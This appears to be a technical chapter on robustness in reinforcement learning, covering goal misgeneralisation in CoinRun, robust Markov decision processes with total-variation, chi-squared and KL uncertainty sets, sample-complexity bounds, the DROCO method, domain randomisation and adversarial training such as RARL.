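$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

At a constant error rate of 1% per step, the chance of completing 500 steps without an error is below 1%. But one error can make the next more likely, as with the robot's wrong turn. If the error rate rises to 20% after the first error and stays there, the expected number of errors in 100 steps is about 8, compared with 1 at the constant rate. If the policy usually recovers within a few steps, the expected number is much closer to 1.

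To find out which case applies, the builder can start some runs away from the usual route, or push the policy off course, and measure how often it errs afterwards. The average error rate on familiar states is not enough to tell.

Langosco and colleagues simulated an extreme case in a grid world, a policy that had memorised one path to the goal and moved at random everywhere else. It succeeds from the usual start and gets stuck when the start moves. They used this case to check a formal way of telling the two failures apart. It compares two probabilities of the observed path $\tau$:

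$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first averages over goals $R$ that a goal-seeking policy might have, and the second over fixed rules $d$ that map observations to actions. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the larger of the two, the policy is pursuing a wrong goal. The method assigned a goal-seeking probability of 0.9999 to a policy that went to the goal's old location, and only 0.07 to the one with the memorised path. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so counting outcomes is more practical there.

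A policy can also reach unfamiliar states just by running for longer than it did in training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields destroyed monsters but gave no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. Tests should therefore run at least as long as the policy will run in use.

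### What more training levels can fix

Reinforcement-learning agents commonly overfit to the environment they train in. In 2019, OpenAI's Procgen suite, which includes CoinRun, addressed this by generating levels automatically, so that researchers could test agents on levels not used in training. The usual measure of overfitting is the generalisation gap, the average return on training levels minus the average on unseen levels from the same generator. A policy trained on too few levels can score well on them by memorising sequences of actions. Memorising no longer works when there are many different levels, so the policy has to learn skills that carry over to new ones.

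Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used this effect on purpose in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. To get weak policies for tasks in Procgen and two other suites, they ran the usual training algorithm on a limited number of tasks. Over the full range of training tasks, these policies earned at most half the return of the fully trained ones. The researchers excluded several environments where they could not meet their targets for the weak policies, so the result shows that small training sets can do this much damage, but not how often they do.

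Training on more levels of the same kind does not correct a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues saw the CoinRun failure after training on 100,000 levels, and Shah and colleagues saw it with almost 100 million levels available for training. Moving the coin helped in both cases.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

If the builder cannot anticipate every difference, the policy could ask an expert when it meets something new. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun. The expert was a second agent trained on levels where the coin had been moved. The first agent asked it for an action whenever a measure of uncertainty crossed a threshold set from training data.

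Using any of the five measures based on the agent's action probabilities to decide when to ask for help worked better than having no help. But with these measures, the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking equally often at random times worked significantly better, probably because an agent running confidently to the right shows little uncertainty about its actions, even when it needs help. An anomaly detector applied to the agent's observations did only about as well as random asking.

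Trinh and colleagues also trained two helpers directly on the test levels to see what better timing could achieve. Both did far better than the earlier methods. The helper given the raw image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper given only the agent's internal features requested help more often when the coin was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. This suggests that the agent's internal features did not represent the coin, in which case no rule based on them could detect that it had moved.

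Answering a single well-chosen question may take less of the expert's time. Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 changed levels without reward and form two candidate goals. A person then chose between the goals by looking at two images. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. However, a company reported this result for its own proprietary algorithm, and the agent, unlike the standard agent, had practised in the changed environment.

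Danesh and colleagues studied a broader version of the problem, in which the policy can hand control to an expert and take it back, but is trained without access to the expert. Each step under the expert's control lowers the score by a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.5, each step of help lowers the score by 0.1 points. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, with more than 2,600 policies in total. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environment.

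To choose among candidate rules for asking the expert for help, the researchers simulated the handover on the training tasks. One of the deliberately weak policies stood in for the learner, and the fully trained policy stood in for the expert. This requires no real expert, but a builder needs a rough idea of how badly the policy will perform after the shift to decide how weak the learner's stand-in should be.

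## Optimising against the worst transition model

A robust Markov decision process allows for transition probabilities that may change after training by replacing the single transition model with a set of possible models, called the uncertainty set. Each policy is evaluated by its robust value, the return it earns under the worst model in the set. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out the theory in 2005 for uncertainty sets that are fully known. Most work since then has studied how to learn a robust policy from samples. The method assumes that rewards and observations are correct and that only the transitions change.

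### The worst case inside the Bellman equation

With $\mathcal P$ for the uncertainty set and $V^{\pi,P}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under transition model $P$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;V^{\pi,P}(s)$$

The policy comes first, and then an imagined opponent, known in this literature as nature, picks the model that hurts that policy most.

Suppose a risky action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, while a safe action is worth 8.5 for certain. Under the nominal model, the risky action is worth 9, so it is the better choice. A total-variation radius of 0.1 allows up to 0.1 of the probability to shift from one next state to another. In the worst case, it shifts from the good state to the bad one. The success rate then falls to 0.8 and the risky action's value to 8, so the robust choice is the safe action. At radius $\rho$,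 the risky action's worst-case value is $9-10\rho$, which falls below the safe action's value once $\rho$ exceeds 0.05.

When decisions follow one another, the same minimum appears at every step. The robust Bellman equation is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}(\rho)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal P_{s,a}(\rho)$ is the ball of radius $\rho$ around the nominal probabilities for that state and action. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, solve it by robust value iteration:

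1. Estimate the nominal probabilities from the frequencies in the samples.
2. Set every $Q(s,a)$ to zero.
3. Set the value of each state to its highest $Q$.
4. For each state and action, find the distribution in its ball that gives the lowest average of these values.
5. Set $Q(s,a)$ to the reward plus $\gamma$ times that average.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the numbers settle, then take the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

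Robust value iteration has the same guaranteed convergence rate as ordinary value iteration, so it needs about as many passes. All the extra computation is in step 4.

### What rectangularity buys and what it costs

Step 4 treats each state-action pair separately. This is valid if the uncertainty set is $(s,a)$-rectangular, meaning that the choice of transition distribution for one pair doesn't restrict the choice for any other. The minimum over whole transition models then splits into a separate minimum for each pair. There is also a single deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

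Real changes are rarely so independent. Suppose a robot's route crosses two bridges, and the wind direction determines which one is slippery. The robot always gets across a dry bridge, gets across a slippery one with probability 0.8, and earns 10 at the end of the route. The route is therefore worth 8 in either wind, ignoring discounting. A rectangular set that allows each bridge to be slippery must also allow both to be slippery at once, which lowers the computed value to 6.4. If another route is worth 7, robust value iteration picks it and loses 1 point to guard against a case that cannot occur. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, identify this as the usual reason for overly conservative policies and note that it gets worse in large state spaces.

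The effect compounds over an episode because the worst-case model can deviate by the full radius at every step. With a radius of 0.1, the chance of getting through 20 steps undisturbed can be as low as $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. If the real disturbance happens once per episode, a per-step radius of that size greatly overstates it.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, cite an earlier result that without rectangularity, even computing the robust value of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. They also point out that running the Bellman equation on a realistic, coupled set does not avoid this difficulty, because whenever the equation gives the right robust values, the problem is equivalent to one with a set that is rectangular across states. When the coupling matters, as with the bridges,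 the equation returns the value for the larger rectangular set, 6.4, instead of the true 8. Some methods do not use the Bellman equation. For example, Liu and Xu cite a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy directly, for non-rectangular sets.

Some sets fall between the two extremes and keep part of the coupling. In an $s$-rectangular set, nature chooses once per state for all actions. Suppose a robot earns 10 for getting through either of two doors, one of which is jammed. If nature chooses separately for each action, it jams both doors and the robot earns nothing. If nature can jam only one door and has to choose before the robot does, a robot that picks a door at random earns 5 on average. A robust policy may therefore need to randomise.

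Other sets use knowledge of what causes the change. In Liu and Xu's linear mixture set, the transition model is a weighted mixture of known models, such as one for a dry building and one for a wet building, and only the weights are uncertain. They show that a total-variation ball large enough to contain all these mixtures can also contain distributions that no mixture produces. However, building the set requires knowing the component models, and the algorithm with the theoretical guarantee needs a planning step that nobody can compute efficiently, so their experiments use approximations.

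Li and colleagues use a similar mixture for problems with continuous states, such as stock control with separate models for low, normal and peak demand. The worst-case mixture can still differ from state to state. The number of samples their method needs for these mixtures grows as $1/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the allowed error in the robust value, so halving the error takes four times the samples. Ordinary learning has the same dependence on $\Delta$, up to logarithmic factors.

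Their paper also describes how values can diverge when robust updates are combined with function approximation, where a formula or network replaces the table of values. The robust update alone shrinks errors, but refitting the approximation after each update can undo this. An earlier guarantee for linear approximations requires that no model in the set make any transition more than $1/\gamma$ times as likely as the nominal model does. The risky action's failure rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so $\gamma$ would have to be below 0.5, but most applications use 0.9 or more.

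### Replacing the search over distributions

Step 4 as written searches over every distribution in the ball, which is slow when there are thousands of possible next states. A dual form gives the same answer from a search over a single number. For total variation it is

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}(\rho)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')=\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\min\big(V(s'),\alpha\big)-\rho\big(\alpha-\min_{s'}V(s')\big)\Big\}$$

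with $\alpha$ between the lowest and highest values of $V$. The formula caps all values at $\alpha$, averages them under the nominal model $P_0$, and subtracts a charge proportional to the radius. For the risky action, the expression in braces is $0.9\alpha-0.1\alpha=0.8\alpha$. It is largest at $\alpha=10$, which gives 8 as before. The cap reflects how nature does the most damage, by taking probability from the best next states first. With a larger radius and more than two next states, the best $\alpha$ drops to the level above which no probability is left.

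Apart from the lowest value, the right-hand side contains only an average under the nominal model, and samples from the nominal environment are enough to estimate it. This makes it possible to learn a robust policy without data from a changed environment.

The chi-squared divergence measures the distance between $p$ and $P_0$ by $\sum_{s'} (p(s')-P_0(s'))^2/P_0(s')$. Its dual, with $V_\alpha$ for the capped values, is

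$$\max_{\alpha}\Big\{\mathbb E_{P_0}[V_\alpha]-\sqrt{\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(V_\alpha)}\Big\}$$

so the robust value is the mean less a multiple of the standard deviation. For the risky action, whose standard deviation is 3, that is $9-3\sqrt\rho$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'} p(s')\log\big(p(s')/P_0(s')\big)$, has the dual

$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{-\lambda\log\mathbb E_{P_0}\big[e^{-V/\lambda}\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}$$

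in which the exponential gives low-value next states extra weight, more so as $\lambda$ gets smaller.

For each of the three distances, the table gives the radius at which the worst transition model lowers the risky action's success rate from 0.9 to a given level.

| Success rate in the worst case | Total variation | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (the choice flips) | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
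| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.044 |
| 0 (failure is certain) | 0.90 | 9.0 | 2.3 |

Radii can be on different scales even when two papers use the same name for the distance. *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) defines total variation without the factor of one half that Shi and colleagues use, so a radius of 0.2 in that paper is a radius of 0.1 in Shi and colleagues' paper.

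The distances also differ in which outcomes they allow. Suppose an action has only ever led to states worth 10 (with probability 0.9) and 5, but the building also contains a stairwell worth 0. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 includes a model that moves probability 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the stairwell, which lowers the action's value from 9.5 to 8.5. Under KL or chi-squared, a model that gives any probability to a next state the nominal model rules out is infinitely far away. Balls of finite radius therefore protect against changes in how often known outcomes occur, but not against new ones.

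This is a problem with small samples, because the learner centres the ball on estimated probabilities. The goods lift from the first section succeeded on both of its logged trips, so its estimated success rate is 1. A KL ball of any radius around that estimate contains nothing else, so the lift keeps its value of 10. A total-variation ball of radius 0.1 lowers the value only to about 9.9, still above the ramp's value. Neither ball includes a success rate near the true one of 0.3, so a robust method that learns from a log still needs the separate penalty for thin coverage.

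### What robustness costs in data

Theorists usually study the cost in data with a generative model, which Chi and colleagues describe as a simulator that returns an independent next state for any state and action the learner asks about. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the number of samples that ordinary learning needs for an error of $\Delta$ is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

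$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2}$$

One might expect robustness to need more. Shi and colleagues proved that with total-variation sets it needs

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\max\{1-\gamma,\rho\}\,\Delta^2}$$

and that no algorithm can do better. This is never more than the ordinary number. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.1$ it is ten times smaller.

Finding the robust policy takes fewer samples because the worst-case transition model can move the policy to the worst state from any state, which makes the states' values more alike. At these settings, the robust values of the best and worst states differ by at most about 9, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. Sampling errors matter less when the values are close together. The reduction in samples applies only to finding the robust policy, which may still collect less reward in the nominal environment.

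With chi-squared sets, on the order of $SA(1+\rho)/((1-\gamma)^4\Delta^2)$ samples are enough. At radii near 1, this many are also necessary, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many as in the ordinary problem, or 100 times as many at $\gamma=0.99$.

For KL sets the picture was unclear until recently. The earliest bound that Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, list contains the factor $e^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, which is about $10^{43}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. Their own bounds depend on the radius and on $p_{\min}$, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the nominal model:

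- When $\rho$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to constants and logarithms.
- When $\rho$ lies between 1 and $\log(1/p_{\min})$, and $p_{\min}$ is at least $1-\gamma$, it needs about $SAe^{\rho}/((1-\gamma)^4\Delta^2)$ samples.
- When $\rho$ is at least $\log(1/p_{\min})$, nature can put all the probability on the worst next state that the nominal model allows. The learner then needs to know only which next states are possible, and about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples are enough whatever the value of $\Delta$.

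In between, the upper and lower bounds do not always match. With $\gamma=0.99$, $p_{\min}=0.0002$ and $\rho=0.0064$, the two rates in Wang and colleagues' tables differ by a factor of about 400. Their introduction gives a general limit on this gap, which is 100 for the same values, so the tables are safer to rely on.

The sets are easier to compare at radii that reduce the risky action's success rate equally, here to 0.8. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $p_{\min}=0.1$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, total variation needs about a tenth as much data as ordinary learning. KL needs between 5 and 20 times as much as ordinary learning, and chi-squared between 7 and 110 times. These are rough figures for the hardest problems, but total variation clearly needs the least data when a simulator can supply any state on request.

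A fixed log does not allow that. Shi and colleagues extend their rates to logs that cover every state-action pair, replacing $SA$, the number of pairs, with one over the rarest pair's share of the log. If the rarest pair makes up one record in 100,000, the data requirement is the same as for a problem with 100,000 pairs, however few pairs there are.

### Learning by interaction

The advantage of total variation disappears when the learner can gather data only by acting in the nominal environment. The worst transition model may lead to states the learner never visits, a problem Ghosh and colleagues call the information deficit.

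Suppose a robot always reaches an office worth 10 during training, but the worst transition model within a total-variation radius of 0.1 sends it to the cellar one time in ten. The robot has never visited the cellar, which has two exits, one worth 5 and the other worth 0. A second building is identical except that the exits are swapped. Training produces the same data in both buildings, so the robot has to guess which exit is better. In at least one building, it loses 0.25 points of robust value per episode or more, however long it trains. Its robust regret, which compares worst-case values instead of actual returns, therefore grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Lu and colleagues proved in 2024 that online learning with total-variation sets is hard in this way in general.

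The difficulty goes away if the lowest robust value is known to be zero. A fail state guarantees this because it gives no reward and has no exit, as when a robot has fallen over and cannot get up. The worst possible transition leads to this state, and since no action helps there, the learner gains no useful information by visiting it. The assumption is reasonable for a walking robot but harder to defend for a recommender system, which can recover from a bad week.

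Ghosh and colleagues avoid the assumption by using chi-squared and KL sets, which contain no unseen next states. For episodes of $H$ steps, their chi-squared algorithm needs about $H^5(1+\rho)SA/\Delta^2$ samples, which matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The KL guarantee is much weaker because it contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, which their lower bound lacks. For a five-step episode this factor is about $5\times10^{21}$, so the guarantee is little help in estimating how much data a real learner would need. The KL bound also grows as the rarest relevant transition gets rarer. Using either set assumes that deployment will bring no new kinds of outcome.

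A different formulation replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on nature for each unit of shift. Suppose the penalty in the risky-action example is $c$ points per unit of total variation. Moving one unit of probability from the good state to the bad one lowers the policy's value by 10 points. If $c$ is 12, nature doesn't change the model and the action keeps its value of 9. If $c$ is 8, nature moves the good state's entire probability of 0.9, and the value, including the penalty, is 7.2. A small change in the penalty can therefore switch the disturbance fully on or off, so the penalty must be chosen as carefully as a radius.

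*Policy Regularized Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an online algorithm for both formulations. It updates a randomised policy gradually and penalises departures from a reference policy, such as an established treatment protocol. This avoids searching for the single best action, which is impractical when actions are continuous. The algorithm's average shortfall per episode decreases as $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. This result relies on transitions being linear in known features, and the experiments use a simulated problem built to fit that assumption.

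### Robust fitted Q-iteration

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI; Panaganti et al., 2022) applies the total-variation dual to offline learning with continuous states. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration repeatedly trains a network to predict, for each record in the log, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The robust version must find the worst case for each state and action, but a log with continuous states rarely contains the same state twice, so there is no set of next states to search over.

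The dual solves this because it needs only averages over nominal data. If a fail state makes the lowest value zero, the part to be maximised is the average of $\min(V(s'),\alpha)-\rho\alpha$. The best $\alpha$ differs between states and actions, so RFQI learns it as a function $g(s,a)$. Each round has two steps:

1. Choose $g$ to maximise the average of $\min\big(V(s'),g(s,a)\big)-\rho\,g(s,a)$ over the log.
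2. Train $Q(s,a)$ to predict $r+\gamma\big[\min\big(V(s'),g(s,a)\big)-\rho\,g(s,a)\big]$.

Here $V(s')$ is the highest current $Q$ value of any action in the next state $s'$. The log must come from the nominal environment, because the ball is centred on the model that generated the log.

The function $g$ can overfit if it is flexible enough to memorise individual records. It then sets $g(s,a)=V(s')$ for each one, and the bracket in step 2 becomes $(1-\rho)V(s')$. Every value shrinks by the same percentage, so the learner no longer distinguishes risky actions from safe ones. For the risky action, the result is 8.1 instead of 8 at a radius of 0.1, and 4.5 instead of 4 at a radius of 0.5. The error always gives too little protection. A builder can check for it by computing the average in step 1 on held-out records, where a memorised $g$ does noticeably worse.

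### DROCO: a small real dataset and a large simulated one

Robot builders often have a few records from the real robot and many from an imperfect simulator. A policy trained on these records has to cope with two gaps, one between the simulator and the real robot, and another between the robot as recorded and the robot after some wear. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem and proposes a method called DROCO. It was presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

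They first showed that the second gap matters by training a simulated hopper with IGDF, an existing method for combining the two kinds of data, and then restricting the hopper's joints. Its score fell by 40.9% under a medium restriction and by 72.4% under a hard one. With only a tenth of the data from the target robot, the score fell further at every level of restriction.

DROCO uses the ordinary update for records from the target robot and a robust update for records from the source, meaning the simulator. The uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far probability may move through the state space. A next state can therefore shift to a nearby position but not to a distant one, which suits physical systems. In place of a search over distributions, the robust update takes the lowest value among states within a distance $d$ of the recorded next state:

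$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\min_{\|\bar s-s'\|\le d}V(\bar s)\Big]$$

Qiao and colleagues present the formula as equivalent to the Wasserstein ball, but their ball limits the average distance moved, while the formula limits each move separately. If two next states are equally likely and $d$ is 0.1, the ball lets one of them move by 0.2 while the other stays where it is. A ledge 0.15 away could then be reached under the ball but not under the formula. Where values drop sharply, the practical method therefore guards against less than the definition covers.

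To find plausible nearby states, DROCO trains several models of the target robot's dynamics. For a source record with next state $s'$, each model $i$ predicts its own next state $s'_i$, and the update becomes

$$r+\gamma\big[V(s')-\beta\,u\big],\qquad u=V(s')-\min_i V(s'_i)$$

If the simulator's next state is worth 10 and three models predict states worth 9, 8.5 and 7, then $u$ is 3. With $\beta=1$ the update uses the lowest prediction, 7, and with $\beta=0.5$ it uses 8.5. The method also replaces the squared error on source records with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, so a few badly wrong values have less effect. IQL then trains the policy.

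The theory behind the models bounds how much DROCO can overestimate a value, but the bound is weak. With seven models that are each off by 0.05 in total variation, it allows an overestimate of about half the largest possible value, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

Those covered four simulated robots with four qualities of data each, where the simulator differed from the target in its joint range. Tested on the unchanged target, DROCO scored a total of 1,105 over the 16 datasets. The best of six alternatives, OTDF, scored 970, and plain IQL on the merged data scored 925. DROCO was best on 9 of the 16, though on one by only 0.1 points. On the other seven, it lost to at least one method without a defence against later changes. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which robustness lowers scores when the target hasn't changed.

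They then also disturbed the target. The table shows results for a running robot trained on expert data. The scores after each disturbance are calculated from the percentage losses they report.

| Method | Undisturbed | Small change to the body | Strongest attack on next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 67 | 39 | 42 |
| OTDF | 80 | 30 | 21 |
| IGDF | 48 | 10 | 8 |

OTDF clearly outperformed DROCO on the undisturbed robot but did clearly worse under any disturbance. DROCO lost 19% when the joints were slightly restricted and 42% when the body was slightly changed. The simulator data contained altered joints but no altered bodies, so part of DROCO's robustness probably comes from training on similar changes.

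### When to use it, and signs of too much caution

This approach fits best when the builder trusts the nominal model or log, expects the transitions to change by a known amount, and cares more about the worst plausible outcome than the average. The number of states should be small enough for a table, or the problem should have a structure that an approximate method can use. If new outcomes are possible, total variation is the natural choice, provided a simulator can reach every state or a fail state exists. If only the frequencies of known outcomes can change, KL or chi-squared sets give a less pessimistic policy. A builder who can vary friction or mass in a simulator may do better to train that way, because the same friction value then applies in every state and the policy does not have to guard against impossible combinations.

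The clearest sign of over-conservatism is a robust value far below anything the policy earns in testing. In the bridge example, the computed value was 6.4, but no wind direction would bring the average return below 8. If such a gap remains after enough runs under the harshest realistic conditions, the uncertainty set contains models that cannot occur. To find them, the builder can print the worst-case distribution that robust value iteration picks for the most common states and actions. If it includes an impossible transition, such as the robot falling down a stairwell on another floor, the set needs a different shape, because a smaller radius would also remove protection against real changes.

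Other signs are a policy that takes the same safe action almost everywhere, or a nominal return that keeps falling as the radius grows while the return under shift stays level. Tuning can also reveal the problem. Qiao and colleagues found that a $\beta$ of 1 or less worked best on most tasks, because taking the lowest of several predictions tends to undervalue states. For the hopper with medium-quality data, the best of the four values they tried was 0.1, a tenth of the penalty in the original robust update.

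## Training in varied and adversarial simulators

With an adjustable simulator, developers can train the policy under varied friction, mass or delay instead of defining a ball of transition probabilities. The main decision is then how to choose the conditions. The simplest method is to draw them at random. Other methods focus training on the draws where the policy does worst, or train a second learner to make the policy fail.

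### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation redraws the simulator's parameters throughout training:

1. Draw a set of parameters $\xi$, such as masses and friction, from ranges fixed in advance.
2. Run the policy for one episode with those values, without giving it $\xi$ as an input.
3. Update the policy with the base learner, using episodes from many draws.
4. Repeat until the average return stops rising.

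With $\mathcal D$ for the distribution of the draws and $V^{\pi,\xi}$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in the simulator with parameters $\xi$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^{\pi,\xi}(s_0)\big]$$

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration on hardware. A seven-jointed arm had to push a puck to within 7 cm of a target. The researchers randomised 95 parameters in simulation: the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass, friction and damping, the height of the table, the gains of the motor controller, and the sensor noise and time between commands, which both varied at every step. They did little to calibrate the simulator, and the simulated and real arms moved quite differently under the same commands.

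The mass of each part of the arm could range from a quarter of its default to four times its default. The researchers drew masses on a logarithmic scale, so halving a part's mass was as likely as doubling it. A uniform draw over the same range would have made parts heavier than the default 80% of the time.

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
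| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomised, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomised, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomised, recurrent memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The policy usually succeeded on the real arm when trained with randomisation, and never did without it. The advantage of recurrent memory is less certain, because the real-arm success rates of the two policies that the recurrent policy beat have standard errors of 10 to 14 percentage points.

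To find out which parameters mattered, Peng and colleagues trained more policies, each with one source of variation removed. Success on the real arm fell from 89% to 64% with fixed masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed time between commands and 25% without sensor noise. Randomization added an average of only 1 to 8 milliseconds to the 40-millisecond command interval, yet removing it lowered success more than fixing masses that had varied over a sixteenfold range. Timing and sensor noise are easy to forget, so simulator builders should include them early when choosing what to randomize.

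As in any threat specification, the ranges should start from measurements, with a margin for error and wear. The results then show whether the list and the ranges are adequate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, define the sim-to-real gap as a policy's score in simulation minus its score on the same metric in reality. For Peng and colleagues' recurrent policy the gap was 2 points, and for the randomised policy without memory it was 16. A large gap suggests that the list lacks something important or that a range is too narrow. If the score is already low in simulation, the ranges may be too wide for one policy to handle. (Liu and colleagues propose similar randomisation for language-model agents that use software tools, with timeout rates and misleading tool names in place of friction and mass.)

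### Why a good average can hide a bad case

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRLS* that domain randomisation maximises the average return over a fixed distribution, not the worst-case return. If the delivery robot trains with a ramp success rate drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 0.8, the ramp is worth 9.3 points on average and the corridor 9.0, so the robot learns to take the ramp. On the wettest days the ramp earns only 8.7, so a worst-case method would choose the corridor.

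Harmful combinations of parameters are also rare in random draws. If a robot falls only when five independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, that combination occurs in one episode in 100,000. Peng and colleagues trained each policy on about a million episodes, so the combination would have come up about ten times, and a policy could fail every time with almost no effect on its average return.

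EPOpt, a 2016 method by Rajeswaran and colleagues, addresses this by training on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the sampled environments. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the objective, known as conditional value at risk:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E\big[V^{\pi,\xi}\;\big|\;V^{\pi,\xi}\le q_\alpha\big]$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction $\alpha$ of the draws. With $\alpha=0.1$, the learner runs 100 episodes with different parameters and updates the policy on the ten with the lowest returns. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives ordinary domain randomisation. The delivery robot switches to the corridor once $\alpha$ is below about 0.38.

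At $\alpha=0.1$, nine tenths of the simulated episodes do not contribute to the update. The lowest returns can also come from bad luck rather than bad conditions, since one episode in five fails even on a dry ramp. Running several episodes per draw and ranking the draws by their average returns reduces this problem but requires more simulation.

M2TD3, published by Tanabe and colleagues in 2022, searches directly for the worst simulator parameters. It builds on TD3, an off-policy algorithm similar to SAC. As Zouitine and colleagues describe it, the critic takes the simulator's parameters as an extra input and learns $Q(s,a,\xi)$. An adversary adjusts $\xi$ to lower $Q(s,\pi(s),\xi)$, while the policy adjusts its action to raise it. M2TD3 can therefore estimate how much slightly lower friction would reduce the return without running a separate batch of episodes for each friction value. Errors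 in the critic can mislead the search. The search can also settle on very low friction when very high friction is worse, because the adversary follows a gradient, which reflects only the effect of small changes.

### An adversary that applies forces

All these methods need a list of parameters that may change. Pinto and colleagues argued that nobody can list every difference between a simulator and reality, but that many differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a force opposing the motion at the point of contact. Their method, robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), trains a second policy, the adversary, to apply such forces to disturb the policy that does the task, called the protagonist.

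Both observe the state $s_t$. The protagonist $\pi$ chooses its action $a_t$ and the adversary $\nu$ chooses forces $b_t$, up to a set limit and at chosen points such as the feet. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's with the sign reversed, which makes this a zero-sum game:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_\nu\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

Training alternates between improving the protagonist for some number of updates with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the protagonist fixed. If the adversary never changed, the protagonist could overfit to its particular pushes.

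The adversary learned fairly subtle disturbances. When a cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would have helped the cart slow down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with its base algorithm, TRPO, alone. RARL's average return was higher on four simulated robots, even when the test included no disturbance. The best RARL policy scored higher than the best TRPO policy on a running robot (5,444 against 5,093) and a walking one (5,854 against 5,418), but about 1% lower on a swimmer and a hopper. RARL also kept more of its return when the researchers changed the robots' mass and friction, although it had trained with a single value of each. The comparison does not include domain randomisation, so it shows that training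 with an adversary is better than no defence, but not whether it is better than training with random parameters.

Tessler and colleagues introduced a similar method, action-robust training, in 2019. The adversary chooses from the same actions as the protagonist, and the robot executes a mixture of the two commands. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) notes that this requires no access to the simulator's internals. The method is suited to simulating weak or inaccurate motors, but it cannot imitate a sideways shove on a robot with no motor to move it sideways.

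### When the adversary wins or training breaks down

The limit on the adversary's force has a large effect on training. RARL with a limit of zero is ordinary training, but Pinto and colleagues warn that an adversary with a very high limit can always stop the protagonist from completing the task. If it can hold a walker on the ground, for example, every action earns the same low reward and the protagonist has nothing to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) adds that for systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy.

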